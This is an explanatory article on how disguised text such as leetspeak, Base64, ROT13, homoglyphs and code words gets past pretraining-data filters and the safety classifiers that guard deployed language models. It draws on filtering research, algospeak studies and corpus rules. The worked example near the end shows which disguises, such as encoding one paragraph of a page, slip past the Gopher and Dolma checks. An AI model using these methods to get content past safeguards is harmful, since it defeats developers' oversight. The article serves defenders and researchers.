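# How coded and obfuscated text gets past pretraining filters and safety classifiers

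## Filters, classifiers and the ways text is disguised

Disguised text is writing whose form or wording someone has changed so that software misses a meaning that the intended reader can still recover. Examples range from writing "p1neapple" for "pineapple" to putting a paragraph through a cipher. The practice is decades older than today's language models, and people often use it for reasons unrelated to them, such as getting past a forum's profanity filter or discussing a sensitive subject without a platform making the post less visible.

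Disguised text became a problem for language models (the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to write by predicting the next piece of a text) because developers use software to screen text at two points. Before training, a pretraining filter selects the documents that a model first learns from, so the model can learn from any disguised text that gets past it. Once the model is in public use, a safety classifier, also known as a guard model or guardrail, labels users' messages and the model's replies as allowed or not. A disguised message that gets past the classifier can draw out an answer that the developer meant to block.

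### Where the automated readers sit

Training datasets are too large for people to read. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, puts the model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens. A token is a chunk of characters, often a whole common word. Some of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. To keep illegal material out, OpenAI may use measures such as keyword rules, model-based classifiers and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files.

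A filter for a corpus of that size has to use little computation per document. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage filter designed to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model. The team had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject and used them as a blocklist, a list of words whose presence triggers removal or further review. Documents with fewer than two listed terms stay in the corpus without further review, as 91.58% of the pretraining documents did. The rest can go on to a small classifier, trained on 198,184 labeled documents, that scores the text as a whole. The filter removes documents that score above a set threshold. Because the classifier ran only on documents the blocklist had flagged, it used an estimated 0.83% of the computation that training the model took.

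Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, scored every document instead. They compared several methods, of which the cheapest was matching text against a list of dangerous names, followed by a simple classifier based on words and word pairs. A much more expensive method was to have Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large commercial model, flag violations of written rules. Sonnet performed best in testing but cost too much to run over the whole corpus, so they used a much smaller model, fine-tuned (trained further) on labeled examples.

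Filtering the training data appeals most to developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without a safety classifier, and nobody can recall the copy. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the Chinese lab Moonshot removed cyberattack-related material from the training data before such a release. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model 81%, and its predecessor 33.3%. These figures don't show how much of the released model's skill comes from attack material that stayed in the training data and how much comes from general programming ability.

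Safety classifiers work on live traffic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes smaller AI systems that detect when a user asks Claude Fable 5 for restricted biology or when the model produces something harmful. When a classifier flags an exchange, a less capable model answers the request. To teach the classifiers what to flag, Anthropic builds training data around a written set of rules. OpenAI combines classifiers with refusals trained into the model and offline detection of misuse. To save computation, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reserves the more compute-intensive check for content that has already been flagged.

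The same software can serve as both a pretraining filter and a safety classifier. For GPT-5, OpenAI applied its Moderation API, a text-screening service, and safety classifiers to the training data. A disguise that defeats such a classifier in one role may well defeat it in the other.

### Tokens

Language models and the classifiers built on them normally receive text as a series of numbers. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary, which often has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Developers usually build this vocabulary by giving separate entries only to character sequences that are common in a large sample of text.

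"Pineapple" is common enough in English that a tokenizer may store it as one entry, or as "pine" and "apple". "P1n3appl3" is too rare for that, so the tokenizer splits it into fragments, perhaps "p", "1", "n", "3", "app", "l" and "3". The exact splits vary between tokenizers. A person sees the same word with three characters swapped, but the model receives two number sequences that may have no entries in common. What it has learned about "pineapple" does not automatically carry over to the fragments, though it can learn the link if the odd spelling appears often enough in contexts that reveal its meaning. A plain blocklist can't learn the link because it only compares characters, so it misses "p1n3appl3" unless that spelling is on the list.

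Most filters keep or drop whole documents, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) examines removing individual tokens, starting from evidence that some tokens influence a model's capabilities more than others. Leetspeak is hard for such a filter to catch because "p", "1" and "n" mean nothing by themselves and can be recognized only from the surrounding text.

### The families of disguise

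Leetspeak replaces letters with similar-looking digits or symbols. It began in the 1980s on bulletin board systems, dial-up forerunners of web forums, where "elite" users could open restricted folders and chat rooms. By one account, they developed it to get past the operators' word filters. The word "algospeak", a blend of "algorithm" and "speak", dates from about 2021 and refers to the substitute words and spellings people use to avoid real or imagined automated moderation.

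| Family | What "pineapple" becomes | What a reader needs to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered spelling and leetspeak | p1n3appl3 | Eyesight, and knowing the word |
| Spaced-out letters | p i n e a p p l e | Eyesight |
| Homoglyphs (look-alike characters) | pineаpple, with a Cyrillic "а" in the middle | Nothing on screen; software needs a table of look-alikes |
| Invisible characters | "pine" and "apple" with a soft hyphen between them | Nothing on screen; software must strip the character |
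| Encoding | cGluZWFwcGxl (Base64) | A public rule |
| Cipher | cvarnccyr (ROT13) | The rule, and for serious ciphers a secret key |
| Code word | hedgehog | Shared culture |
| Switch of language | nanasi (Swahili) | Knowledge of the language |

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) groups most of these disguises into a single family of attacks on chatbots, which includes misspellings, split words, Base64, other scripts and little-used languages. The differences within that family matter to a defender because they determine what it takes to undo each disguise.

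Homoglyphs and invisible characters change the text a computer stores without visibly changing it on screen. Latin "a" and Cyrillic "а" look alike, but in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, they are 97 and 1072. A soft hyphen is invisible unless a word breaks there at the end of a line. Software can reverse much of this by normalization, which rewrites text into one standard form before it is filtered or classified. Spaced-out letters are harder to handle, because a filter that ignores spaces will also find words that nobody wrote. For example, a forum that banned "tea" would flag "not easy".

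Base64, which email programs use to send attachments, turns every three bytes of data into four characters from a set of 64. Anyone who recognizes it can decode it. ROT13 shifts each letter 13 places in the 26-letter alphabet, so applying it twice restores the original. If text is encrypted with a modern cipher, a filter without the secret key can at best detect that something unreadable is there.

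Code words are a different problem because no decoding rule can recover their meaning. If a group uses "hedgehog" to mean pineapples, the word is still correctly spelled, gets ordinary tokens and fits naturally in a sentence, and nothing on the page shows the second meaning. A filter would need evidence of how that group talks, and a blocklist entry for "hedgehog" would catch every page about actual hedgehogs. Switching languages is partly similar, since text in Swahili, for example, is ordinary writing to people who speak it. The switch hides text only when the filter doesn't cover a language the intended reader knows.

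### When a disguise works

A disguise succeeds when the intended reader can recover the meaning but the filter can't detect it. A leetspeak spelling that everybody uses will eventually be blocklisted, while text encoded with a key that its readers have lost will get past any filter that checks for its meaning, but those readers won't understand it either. Which disguises work changes as filters or readers get better at decoding them.

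That intended reader may be a person or a language model. Someone who misspells a word on social media is writing for other people, while someone who pastes Base64 into a chatbot expects the model to decode it. The writer of an old forum post that ends up in pretraining data probably never had a model in mind, so what matters is whether the model still learns the disguised word's meaning from thousands of posts that use it in place of the plain one.

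When disguised text is meant for a model, the filter is often at a disadvantage because it is smaller than that model. The classifier that Chen and colleagues ran over their corpus was much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, itself a small commercial model, and Anthropic describes its deployed classifiers as smaller than the model they guard. A smaller classifier can still catch disguised text, because it has one narrow task and its developers can train it on disguised examples. It can also flag a block of Base64 as suspicious without decoding it. Context helps too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a classifier that evaluates a model's output together with the conversation that led to it, as a defense against obfuscation. An answer about storing hedgehogs, for example, looks merely odd to a classifier that doesn't have the earlier message setting up the code.

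### Precision, recall and rare targets

Recall and precision measure how well a filter works. Recall is the share of unacceptable documents that the filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged documents that are unacceptable. A false positive is an acceptable document that the filter flags, and the false positive rate is the share of all acceptable documents that it flags.

Precision depends heavily on how rare the target is. Let x be the share of target documents in the corpus, r the recall and f the false positive rate. The filter correctly flags a share xr of all documents and wrongly flags a share (1 − x)f, so

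precision = xr / (xr + (1 − x)f).

Suppose one in a thousand of a million documents is a target, and a filter has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The filter catches 900 of the 1,000 targets, but it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 acceptable documents. Its precision is 900 / 10,890, or about 8%, so roughly eleven of every twelve flagged documents are acceptable. To raise precision to 50% at the same recall, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.09%.

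Blocklists can flag many harmless documents, which is one reason to have a classifier review what they flag. In the specialist material that O'Brien and colleagues added for a last phase of training, the blocklist flagged 9.36% of documents, and only 4.96% were still marked for removal after the classifier's review. If the classifier was right about the documents it cleared, at most 53% of those the blocklist flagged needed to be removed.

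Developers of deployed systems tend to publish the share of all traffic that gets flagged, which is the denominator of precision. At the June 2026 launch, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both misuse and false alarms, so precision can't be calculated from it alone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, as a "safety margin" that reduces the chance of a harmful one getting through. In August, a retrained biology classifier cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's testing, which gives some idea of how wide that margin had been.

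The right balance between precision and recall depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For a detector of attacks on a chatbot, Giarrusso and colleagues argue that recall matters more, because letting malicious prompts through is worse than blocking some harmless ones. In filtering training data, a single false positive does almost no harm, but many can remove a subject from the data. Chen and colleagues observed that an overly aggressive filter for weapons content mainly made the model worse at ordinary chemistry and biology.

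Chen and colleagues rated their classifiers by F1 score, an average of precision and recall that drops sharply if either is low. Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small model scored 0.94. Both scores apply only to the test set, which consisted of synthetic documents written by language models. When the team added Sonnet as a second check on real documents, the filtering no longer lowered the trained model's score on harmful questions and instead raised it slightly. They suspect this happened because real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

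Disguised text makes this worse, because the people or models that label a test set can miss it too. Suppose the million documents above held another 500 targets in a code that both the labelers and the filter missed. Measured recall would still be 90%, but true recall would be 900 out of 1,500, or 60%. Precision would not change.

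## Algospeak: wording meant for people and not for machines

Someone who writes algospeak wants as many people as possible to understand a post without the platform's moderation software detecting its meaning. Traditional secret writing, by contrast, is meant to keep other people out. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) explains the difference using the psychologist Herbert Clark's distinction between the people a speaker addresses and the bystanders who overhear, which in algospeak means the moderation algorithm.

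### Who writes algospeak

For *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023) asked 19 TikTok creators why they use algospeak. They started with 70 well-known examples from news stories and social media, such as "seggs" for "sex", "le$bean" for "lesbian" and "unalive" for "dead" or "kill". They searched TikTok for each one and contacted 198 creators whose videos used them. The 19 who agreed to be interviewed were 19 to 32 years old, mostly American, and had at least 14,000 followers each.

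The creators made videos about subjects including sex education, LGBTQ life, race and books. Most had received at least one notice that a video broke TikTok's rules, such as those on nudity or harassment, and some had lost videos or been temporarily unable to upload. They thought their videos were harmless and that the software was matching words regardless of context. One creator who makes educational videos about sexual assault wrote out the word "harassment", and TikTok removed the video for breaking its rule against harassment. Another used an emoji in place of "murder" when discussing novels.

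Several of the creators believed that TikTok had learned to recognize "s3x", so they switched to "seggs", and later to emoji and gestures. Klug likewise says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that if people write "B00BS", TikTok soon learns to detect it and they move to new codes. Some creators also wrote captions aimed at the algorithm, labeling videos of people in revealing clothes "fake body" in the hope that the software would not count them as nudity.

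The team interviewed people who already used algospeak, so the interviews can't show how common it is. The creators also couldn't see how TikTok's software worked. One estimated that algospeak succeeded 90% of the time, but couldn't know what would have happened to the same video in plain words.

### How much of the moderation is real

TikTok's violation notices show that it removed videos, but not which word, if any, was the cause. The evidence that the company attached rules to particular phrases is stronger. When the interviewers searched for their 70 examples in 2022, three of the terms (two codes for suicide and one for cannabis) returned no videos, only reminders of the community guidelines or crisis hotline numbers. *Censorship by TikTok*, an encyclopedia article, cites a 2022 newspaper report that TikTok's automatic subtitles had replaced terms such as "labor camp" with asterisks.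 Neither case shows that TikTok showed a video to fewer people because of a word in it.

Five of the 19 creators felt that TikTok had shadowbanned them, meaning it had hidden their videos from other users without saying so. Three others thought creators sometimes jump to that conclusion when a video gets fewer views than they hoped, and one of them called algospeak "a hyper-paranoid kind of language".

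In BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025), YouTube denies having a list of banned words, and Meta and TikTok make similar denials. The article also gives reasons to distrust the companies. Documents leaked in 2019 showed that TikTok had told moderators to suppress posts by users who were "ugly", poor or disabled, and Meta openly limited the reach of political content between 2023 and 2025. A creator who disguises a political post may therefore be right that the platform limits political content but mistaken about how it does so.

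A code can also spread when there is nothing to evade. In August 2025, people posting about protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles called them a "music festival", supposedly to fool the algorithms. The linguist Adam Aleksic found no evidence that platforms were suppressing news of the protests. He says viewers engaged with the coded videos because they enjoyed being in on the joke. Those videos did better than plainly worded ones, which convinced people that the censorship was real.

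Separating these explanations requires matched videos that differ only in their wording. The advocacy group Accelerate Change tried a similar test with 20 paired videos. According to Gizmodo, videos that showed election terms on a handwritten sign got three times as many views as near-identical ones in which the speaker said them aloud. The group concluded that TikTok suppresses election content, which is possible, but viewers may instead have found the signs more interesting. With so few videos, one or two popular ones could also account for much of the gap.

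Because creators are unsure what moderation software looks for, they disguise words it may not be looking for, in videos that break no rules. People with more to hide use the same methods. Anti-vaccination groups on Facebook, for example, took names like "dance party". An odd spelling is therefore weak evidence that a page is unacceptable, and a pretraining filter that dropped every page containing algospeak would lose a good deal of sex education material and book reviews.

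### Measuring the trade-off

Fillies and colleagues tried to measure how much a writer can alter a message before readers stop understanding it. They wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19, each 10 to 15 words long, and checked that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, classified all of them as misinformation. They then had GPT-4o pick the six words in each statement that most influenced its classification. A researcher altered these words by hand, starting with the most influential, to produce versions with about 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the statement changed. Each level adds roughly one altered word because the statements are so short.

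The researcher repeated this for seven strategies, which gave 20 × 5 × 7 = 700 items. The strategies come from *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak* (Fillies and Paschke, 2024), which bases its taxonomy on the 70 examples from the TikTok interviews.

Seven language models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.5, then performed two tasks. As detectors, they classified each item by whether it contained misinformation, and the majority result of three runs counted. As interpreters, they tried to restore the altered words, and an answer counted as correct if it was at least 95% similar to the original.

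The team expected both abilities to follow an S-shaped curve. If d is the level of alteration, the share of readers who understand the message is roughly

U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β))).

The share of readers who understand starts near 1 and falls toward 0 as d grows. At d = β the exponent is zero, so half the readers understand. The number α sets how steeply the curve falls around that midpoint. Readers who share more background with the writer have a higher β because they can understand more heavily altered text.

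The "majority understandable modulation" point is the level beyond which most readers can no longer follow the message. For a single curve like this one, it is the midpoint β. The paper also uses the same term for the midpoint of the detection curve, where half the statements escape. If D(d) is the share of messages that the detector flags at level d, an evader does best at the level that maximizes U(d) × (1 − D(d)), the share understood times the share that escapes.

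The paper gives its fullest results for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The examples in this table are stand-ins for the COVID-19 terms.

| Strategy | What "pineapple" might become | Level at which half the statements escape | Level at which half the altered words are beyond recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | p1n3appl3 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Sound-alike spelling | pynappel | Not reached | Not reached |
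| Misspelling that makes another word | pinnacle | 4.18 | 4.59 |
| Abbreviation | PA | 4.33 | 4.07 |
| Emoji | A picture of the fruit | 3.78 | 1.46 |
| Paraphrase | spiky fruit | 4.43 | 0.76 |
| Code word | hedgehog | 2.71 | 0.85 |

It took about 2.7 code words for half the statements to escape detection, but only 0.85 for GPT-4o-mini's recovery of the meaning to fall below half. Misspellings had almost no effect on either detection or recovery. Even at the highest level of misspelling, GPT-4o-mini still flagged over 80% of the statements and could restore most of the words. The paper attributes this to familiar substitutions, such as "3" for "e", which language models have seen many times.

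On the fitted curves for code words, the evader's product U(d) × (1 − D(d)) never exceeds about 0.03. At the levels where GPT-4o-mini could still understand the code words, it also flagged nearly every statement. An evader whose readers had no more information than GPT-4o-mini would gain very little from new code words.

The appendix gives 3.70 instead of 2.71 as the detection midpoint for code words, but 2.71 fits the rest of the paper better. The paper reports that 80% of statements escaped detection at level four. A curve with the published slope gives 87% at that level if the midpoint is 2.71, but only 61% if it is 3.70.

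The other six models showed the same contrast when used as detectors, with midpoints between 1.7 and 2.7 for code words and above 4.7 for misspellings. With code words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast stopped detecting the misinformation soonest, before much smaller models did. One possible reason is that once its key words are replaced, a statement no longer makes a literal false claim about COVID-19, so a model that reads more carefully is more likely to pass it.

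The models differed more as interpreters. All six had low midpoints for code words, between 0.5 and 1.2. With misspellings, only Claude Sonnet 4.5, like GPT-4o-mini, never reached a midpoint. Llama's misspelling midpoint was 1.6, and those of the Mistral and Qwen models were 0.8, not far above their 0.5 for code words. GPT-4o and Grok had misspelling midpoints below zero, lower than for code words, but the curves fitted the data so badly that these figures mean little.

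### What the experiment can support

The experiment had no human readers. People see a post alongside a video, a thread and other posts by the same person, and they may already know the code. The models saw only a single sentence, with substitutes a researcher had chosen for the experiment. Even an older model did much better with algospeak terms already in use. Fillies and Paschke found that GPT-4 correctly interpreted 79.4% of them on their own and 98.5% with an example sentence. The 0.85 figure is therefore best read as a measure of how hard it is to guess a new code, and it is weak evidence of how well a community understands its own.

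The scoring was strict, too. A reader can follow a sentence without restoring every word, and a near-synonym might fall short of 95% similarity.

The way the team built the statements may also have made evasion look easier than it is. The researcher changed words in order of their importance to GPT-4o, which an ordinary social media user wouldn't know. And because every item was misinformation, the experiment couldn't measure how often the models would have flagged harmless statements with the same alterations. The team suspects that models sometimes flag odd-looking text without recovering its meaning. Such a detector would do well on this test but would also flag the sex educators.

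The exact midpoints probably won't carry over to other subjects, because the test used one topic, 20 original statements and six points on each curve (the five levels plus the unaltered text). The ranking for detection is more believable, because code words got past all seven models at lower levels than misspellings did. This makes sense, since a code word replaces the whole original word instead of altering part of it. The recovery results don't support the same ranking, because the gap was small in some models and reversed in others.

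Fillies and colleagues argue that moderators gain when evaders have to move from loose paraphrases to fixed codes, because evaders then have to teach each code to their audience, and the message can't influence people who haven't learned the code.

### Coded language in Chinese reviews

Codes from real life are harder to study because somebody has to find them first. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, looked for them in Google Maps reviews of American businesses. Some Chinese-speaking customers write reviews that seem harmless or even positive in machine translation but warn other Chinese speakers away. For example, the Chinese for "newspaper eat" sounds like "not tasty" when said quickly. Unlike most algospeak on TikTok, these codes are meant to keep some people, as well as software, from understanding the message.

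The researchers read 5,391 Chinese-language restaurant reviews and found coded language in only 19 of them, or 0.35%. From these and another 23 examples from news stories and social media, they compiled a dictionary of 100 coded expressions, then searched a much larger set of reviews for them. They checked the matches by hand, added any new expressions to the dictionary and searched again until they found no more. The collection has 7,744 labeled reviews, 900 of them coded, in seven classes. The last column of the table gives the F1 score for each class when DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, classified the reviews.

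| Class | Example or description | Reviews | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous homophone | "Fried chicken", a real phrase that sounds like "super" | 333 | 0.47 |
| Non-lexical homophone | "Grey often", a meaningless phrase that sounds like "very" | 292 | 0.59 |
| Phonetic substitution | Latin letters or phonetic symbols in place of characters | 200 | 0.51 |
| Emoji substitution | Emoji for "spicy chicken", which sounds like "trash" | 48 | 0.42 |
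| Cipher | A whole sentence with no clear literal meaning | 47 | 0.74 |
| Orthographic substitution | The character for "eat" written as two separate characters | 34 | 0.48 |
| Cross-lingual phonetic encoding | Characters meaning "old virtue", which sound like English "good" | 7 | 0.40 |

DeepSeek did best on ciphers, which look like gibberish. It did worse on homophones that form a real phrase than on those that don't. Codes that look like normal writing, such as "hedgehog" for pineapple, are harder to notice.

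In a simpler test, five models classified reviews by whether they contained coded language. Their prompt included a definition and examples from the taxonomy. DeepSeek had the highest F1 score, 0.78, with precision of 0.77 and recall of 0.79. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest recall, 0.92, but its precision was 0.67. The small Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision, 0.80, but its recall was only 0.43. GPT-5-mini had an F1 score of 0.74, and Llama 3.1 8B had 0.46.

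No model led on every measure because the models differed in how readily they flagged a review. Gemini flagged many, so it caught more of the coded reviews but also wrongly flagged more ordinary ones. Qwen flagged few and missed more of the coded reviews. No model was so much better at telling the two kinds of review apart that it led on both precision and recall.

All of these precision figures would be lower in ordinary use. Coded reviews make up about 12% of the collection, compared with 0.35% of the restaurant reviews that the researchers read in full. If DeepSeek's scores describe the whole collection, it wrongly flagged about 3% of the uncoded reviews. With the same error rate, its precision would drop from 77% to about 8% if coded reviews were as rare as they were among the restaurant reviews. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the collection includes uncoded reviews that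 the dictionary search picked out for their resemblance to coded ones.

Recall is uncertain for a different reason. The two annotators agreed almost perfectly on which reviews were coded, but outside the restaurant sample they mostly saw reviews that the search had found. The search would have missed a new code that shared nothing with the dictionary, and the recall figures would not have included those misses.

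The researchers also had the models predict each review's star rating, to test whether the codes interfered with understanding. When they replaced the codes with their plain meanings, Llama's mean squared error fell from 1.30 to 0.89 and GPT-5-mini's from 0.68 to 0.55. DeepSeek's error barely changed, from 0.80 with the codes to 0.82 with their plain meanings. It rose to 1.16 when a blank marker replaced each code, so DeepSeek had apparently been getting useful information from the coded words.

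### When a code becomes an ordinary word

University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024) describes many algospeak terms as niche or briefly popular, though a few spread to other platforms or into offline use. Some survive because they are useful for more than avoiding suppression. "Le dollar bean", from a spelling of "lesbian" with a dollar sign, became a popular way for lesbian TikTok users to describe themselves, and writers use other terms to show which side of a political argument they are on.

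"Unalive" has spread furthest. WBUR (2026), a Boston public radio station, traced it from a children's Spider-Man cartoon to TikTok mental health communities trying to avoid censorship. Aleksic told the language podcast Grammar Girl that middle-school children now say it aloud. But Dash (2026) writes in *We are going to kill "unalive"* that people born in the twentieth century usually don't know the word unless they have children or study internet culture.

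As a code spreads, more of the intended readers understand it, but so do moderators and the people who write blocklists. "Unalive" is easy to block because it has no older everyday meaning. "Accountant", which some TikTok users write for "sex worker", is hard to block because it is also an ordinary word. Even blocking "unalive" would catch support groups and schoolchildren's jokes along with anything dangerous, because the word identifies the subject but not the writer's purpose.

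"Unalive" is still widely used on TikTok. BBC News asks why the company hasn't suppressed the word by now if it really wanted to limit videos about murder. TikTok may never have filtered for the subject, or it may accept the euphemism, and in either case using the word no longer does much to conceal what a video is about.

Wan and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Chinese reviews. The most common code, the character for "drip" in place of a grammatical particle, appeared 102 times, and reviewers mostly used it to sound cute. A filter can learn popular codes from examples, but those codes hide the least. Of the 184 distinct coded expressions, 111 appeared only once, so a list compiled from past reviews would miss many of the codes in new ones.

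## How language identification and quality rules sort disguised web pages

Before a filter checks a web page for harmful content, other software usually checks whether the page is readable text in the right language. Developers added these checks to remove junk such as error messages and bare product lists, but the checks also remove some disguised text, mostly by accident. Whether a disguised page passes them depends largely on how much of the text the writer has disguised and hardly at all on what it says.

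Commercial developers rarely publish their filtering thresholds, so the best-documented examples come from open corpora. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) lists every threshold for an English corpus of three trillion tokens, most of it from Common Crawl. Many of the rules come from *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which describes how DeepMind trained its Gopher model. The Gopher rules are still used, for example in the recent pipeline described in *FLUX* (2026), which adds some stricter ones.

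### Extraction and the language score

The first stage extracts plain text from HTML, the code behind a web page. Extraction tools are designed to keep the main text and discard menus and other boilerplate. They don't check spelling, so a disguised paragraph in the body of an article is as likely to be kept as a plain one. Common Crawl saves pages without running their scripts, so the corpus lacks text that a script would have loaded.

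Pipelines also delete duplicates, and Dolma's checks for exact copies of paragraphs. A leetspeak or ROT13 version of a paragraph doesn't match the original, so both can stay in the dataset.

Next, a language identifier estimates which language the text is in. The most common one, fastText, learns which short sequences of characters are typical of each language, then gives every page a score between 0 and 1 for English. Dolma kept only pages that scored at least 0.5, which removed 61.7% of its web data by size. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists cutoffs from 0.5 to 0.99 for other corpora, but the highest are for other identifiers, whose scores aren't directly comparable with fastText's.

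A low cutoff keeps unusual varieties of English from being filtered out. When Soldaini and colleagues tested their cutoff on spoken and written English from nine countries, every document passed. A page with a few dozen odd spellings is likely to pass too, because most of its character sequences are still typical of English.

### The Gopher rules

The remaining pages then go through rules based on simple counts. Lucy and colleagues applied the Gopher rules to pages that fastText had already scored as probably English, taken from millions of websites. The last column shows how often each rule removed a page, and a page can fail several rules at once.

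| Rule | A page passes if | Pages that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Length | It has 50 to 100,000 words | About 20% |
| Repetition | Repeated lines and phrases stay below set limits | 11–14% |
| Stop words | It contains at least two of eight very common words | 9–10% |
| Letters | At least 80% of its words contain a letter | 3–4% |
| Word length | The average word has 3 to 10 characters | About 1% |
| Symbols | It has at most one symbol for every ten words | 0.1–0.2% |

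The symbol rule counts only hash signs and ellipses as symbols, so a page full of dollar signs and at signs in place of letters passes it. The letter rule is also lenient, since a word like "p1n3appl3" needs only one letter to count.

The stop-word rule is the most effective against disguised text. It requires a document to contain at least two of the words "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with", and it is hard to write 50 words of English prose without doing so. *FineWeb2* (2025) extends the rule to other languages by listing each language's most frequent words and requiring two per document. It explains that common words are little indication of a text's quality, but their absence can be a sign of gibberish or a page whose language was misidentified.

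Failing the rule is still poor evidence that a page is disguised. In the sample Lucy and colleagues used, 20% of pages from women's fashion sites failed it, presumably because many of them contain product lists rather than sentences.

### Perplexity

Some pipelines also score how closely a page resembles text that the developers consider good, often Wikipedia. One such score is perplexity, which measures how badly a small language model trained on Wikipedia predicts the page. If the page has N words and the model gives the i-th word the probability pᵢ, then

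perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A perplexity of 300 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 300 equally likely words.

Because the formula averages over the whole page, a few strange words raise the perplexity only slightly. Suppose a 600-word page has a perplexity of 300 and uses "pineapple" 12 times, each time with a probability of 1 in 3,000. If the writer changes every one to "p1n3appl3" and the probability of each falls to 1 in a million, the perplexity rises only to about 337. A page entirely in ROT13 would have a very high perplexity because nearly every word would be that improbable.

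Pages with high perplexity aren't always removed. The tool that scored Dolma's pages put 49.6% of them in the group least like Wikipedia. Soldaini and colleagues kept that group and relied on the Gopher rules and a punctuation rule to clean it. They report that the Gopher rules removed many high-perplexity documents, such as random strings. A later check still could not identify the language of 0.86% of the documents in the finished corpus. Some of these could be disguised text, but lists and fragments would probably also be unidentifiable.

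### One page in five versions

Suppose a gardening site has a 600-word page on growing pineapples, in six paragraphs of equal length, averaging 4.5 letters per word. It begins, "Cut the top off a ripe pineapple, and set it in a pot of soil that drains well." The table shows how five versions of the page would do. The first three columns of results come from counting, and the English score is an estimate based on how fastText works.

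| Version | How it begins | Word length | Letters | Stop words | English score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | Cut the top off a ripe pineapple | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Leetspeak | Cut th3 t0p 0ff 4 r1p3 p1n34ppl3 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Uncertain |
| ROT13 | Phg gur gbc bss n evcr cvarnccyr | Pass | Pass | Usually fail | Probably fail |
| Base64 | Q3V0IHRoZSB0b3Ag | Fail | Pass | Fail | Probably fail |
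| Plain English with one encoded paragraph | Cut the top off a ripe pineapple | Pass | Pass | Pass | Probably pass |

The leetspeak version replaces every "a", "e", "i" and "o" with a digit. All eight stop words contain at least one of those letters, so none remains. But a document needs only two stop words to pass the rule, and a single sentence left in normal spelling will probably contain them. Changing only the word "pineapple" doesn't affect the stop-word count.

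*FLUX* limits digits to 15% of a page's characters, a rule better suited to catching thorough leetspeak. The opening sentence above is far over that limit, with 23 of its 60 letters changed to digits.

ROT13 replaces each letter with another and keeps every word the same length, so the word-length and letter rules can't detect it. The stop-word rule nearly always can, but ROT13 turns "or" into "be", which is on the stop-word list. Dolma requires two different words from the list, so a ROT13 page fails however often it contains "be". Some versions of the rule count occurrences instead, and a ROT13 page passes those if the original used "or" at least twice. The page would still have to get past the language score and, in *FLUX*, a rule that stop words make up at least a fifth of the text.

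The Base64 version is about 4,400 characters long and has no spaces, so it counts as a single word and fails the 50-word minimum. Email programs break Base64 into lines of 76 characters. With those line breaks, the page would have 58 "words" and pass the minimum, but it would still fail because the words would average about 76 characters and the limit is 10.

Encoding only one paragraph of a six-paragraph page avoids nearly all of these problems. A 100-word paragraph becomes a Base64 string of about 736 characters, which raises the page's average word length from 4.5 to about 6. The writer could encode roughly 43% of the page before the average reached 10. Dolma uses the median word length instead of the mean, and one very long word barely changes the median. ROT13 doesn't change word length. The other five paragraphs supply plenty of stop words and keep most of the text recognizably English.

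Dolma's punctuation rule could catch the Base64 paragraph, but only if the encoded text happens to be split across enough lines. The rule removes documents in which more than half the lines don't end in a period or similar mark. If the Base64 takes up ten lines and the five plain paragraphs take up one each, ten of the page's 15 lines fail and the rule removes the whole page. If the Base64 were one unbroken line, only one of six lines would fail and the page would stay.

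A page in plain English that calls pineapples "hedgehogs" throughout passes every one of these tests.

### Disguised text in rare-language corpora

Filters for an English-only corpus discard pages that don't look like English. In a multilingual corpus, the language identifier may assign such a page to another language, because many identifiers can only output labels from a fixed list, which has none for text that isn't in any language.

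In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) at Google Research trained language identifiers on up to 1,629 languages. These did well on clean test sentences but much worse on web text. When people checked samples of the web text that such a model had collected for 17 less common languages, the median share of sentences in the right language was 5.5%.

One cause was text with a space after every letter. Caswell and colleagues call this "antspeak", citing a news story about a Facebook group whose members pretended to be ants. It made up 72.1% of the text labeled Lambadi, a language of India, in their crawl, and most of the text with that label was really Telugu. They found the same problem in OSCAR, a public corpus that other researchers had built with fastText. Its entire Neapolitan section, only 61 sentences, was antspeak.

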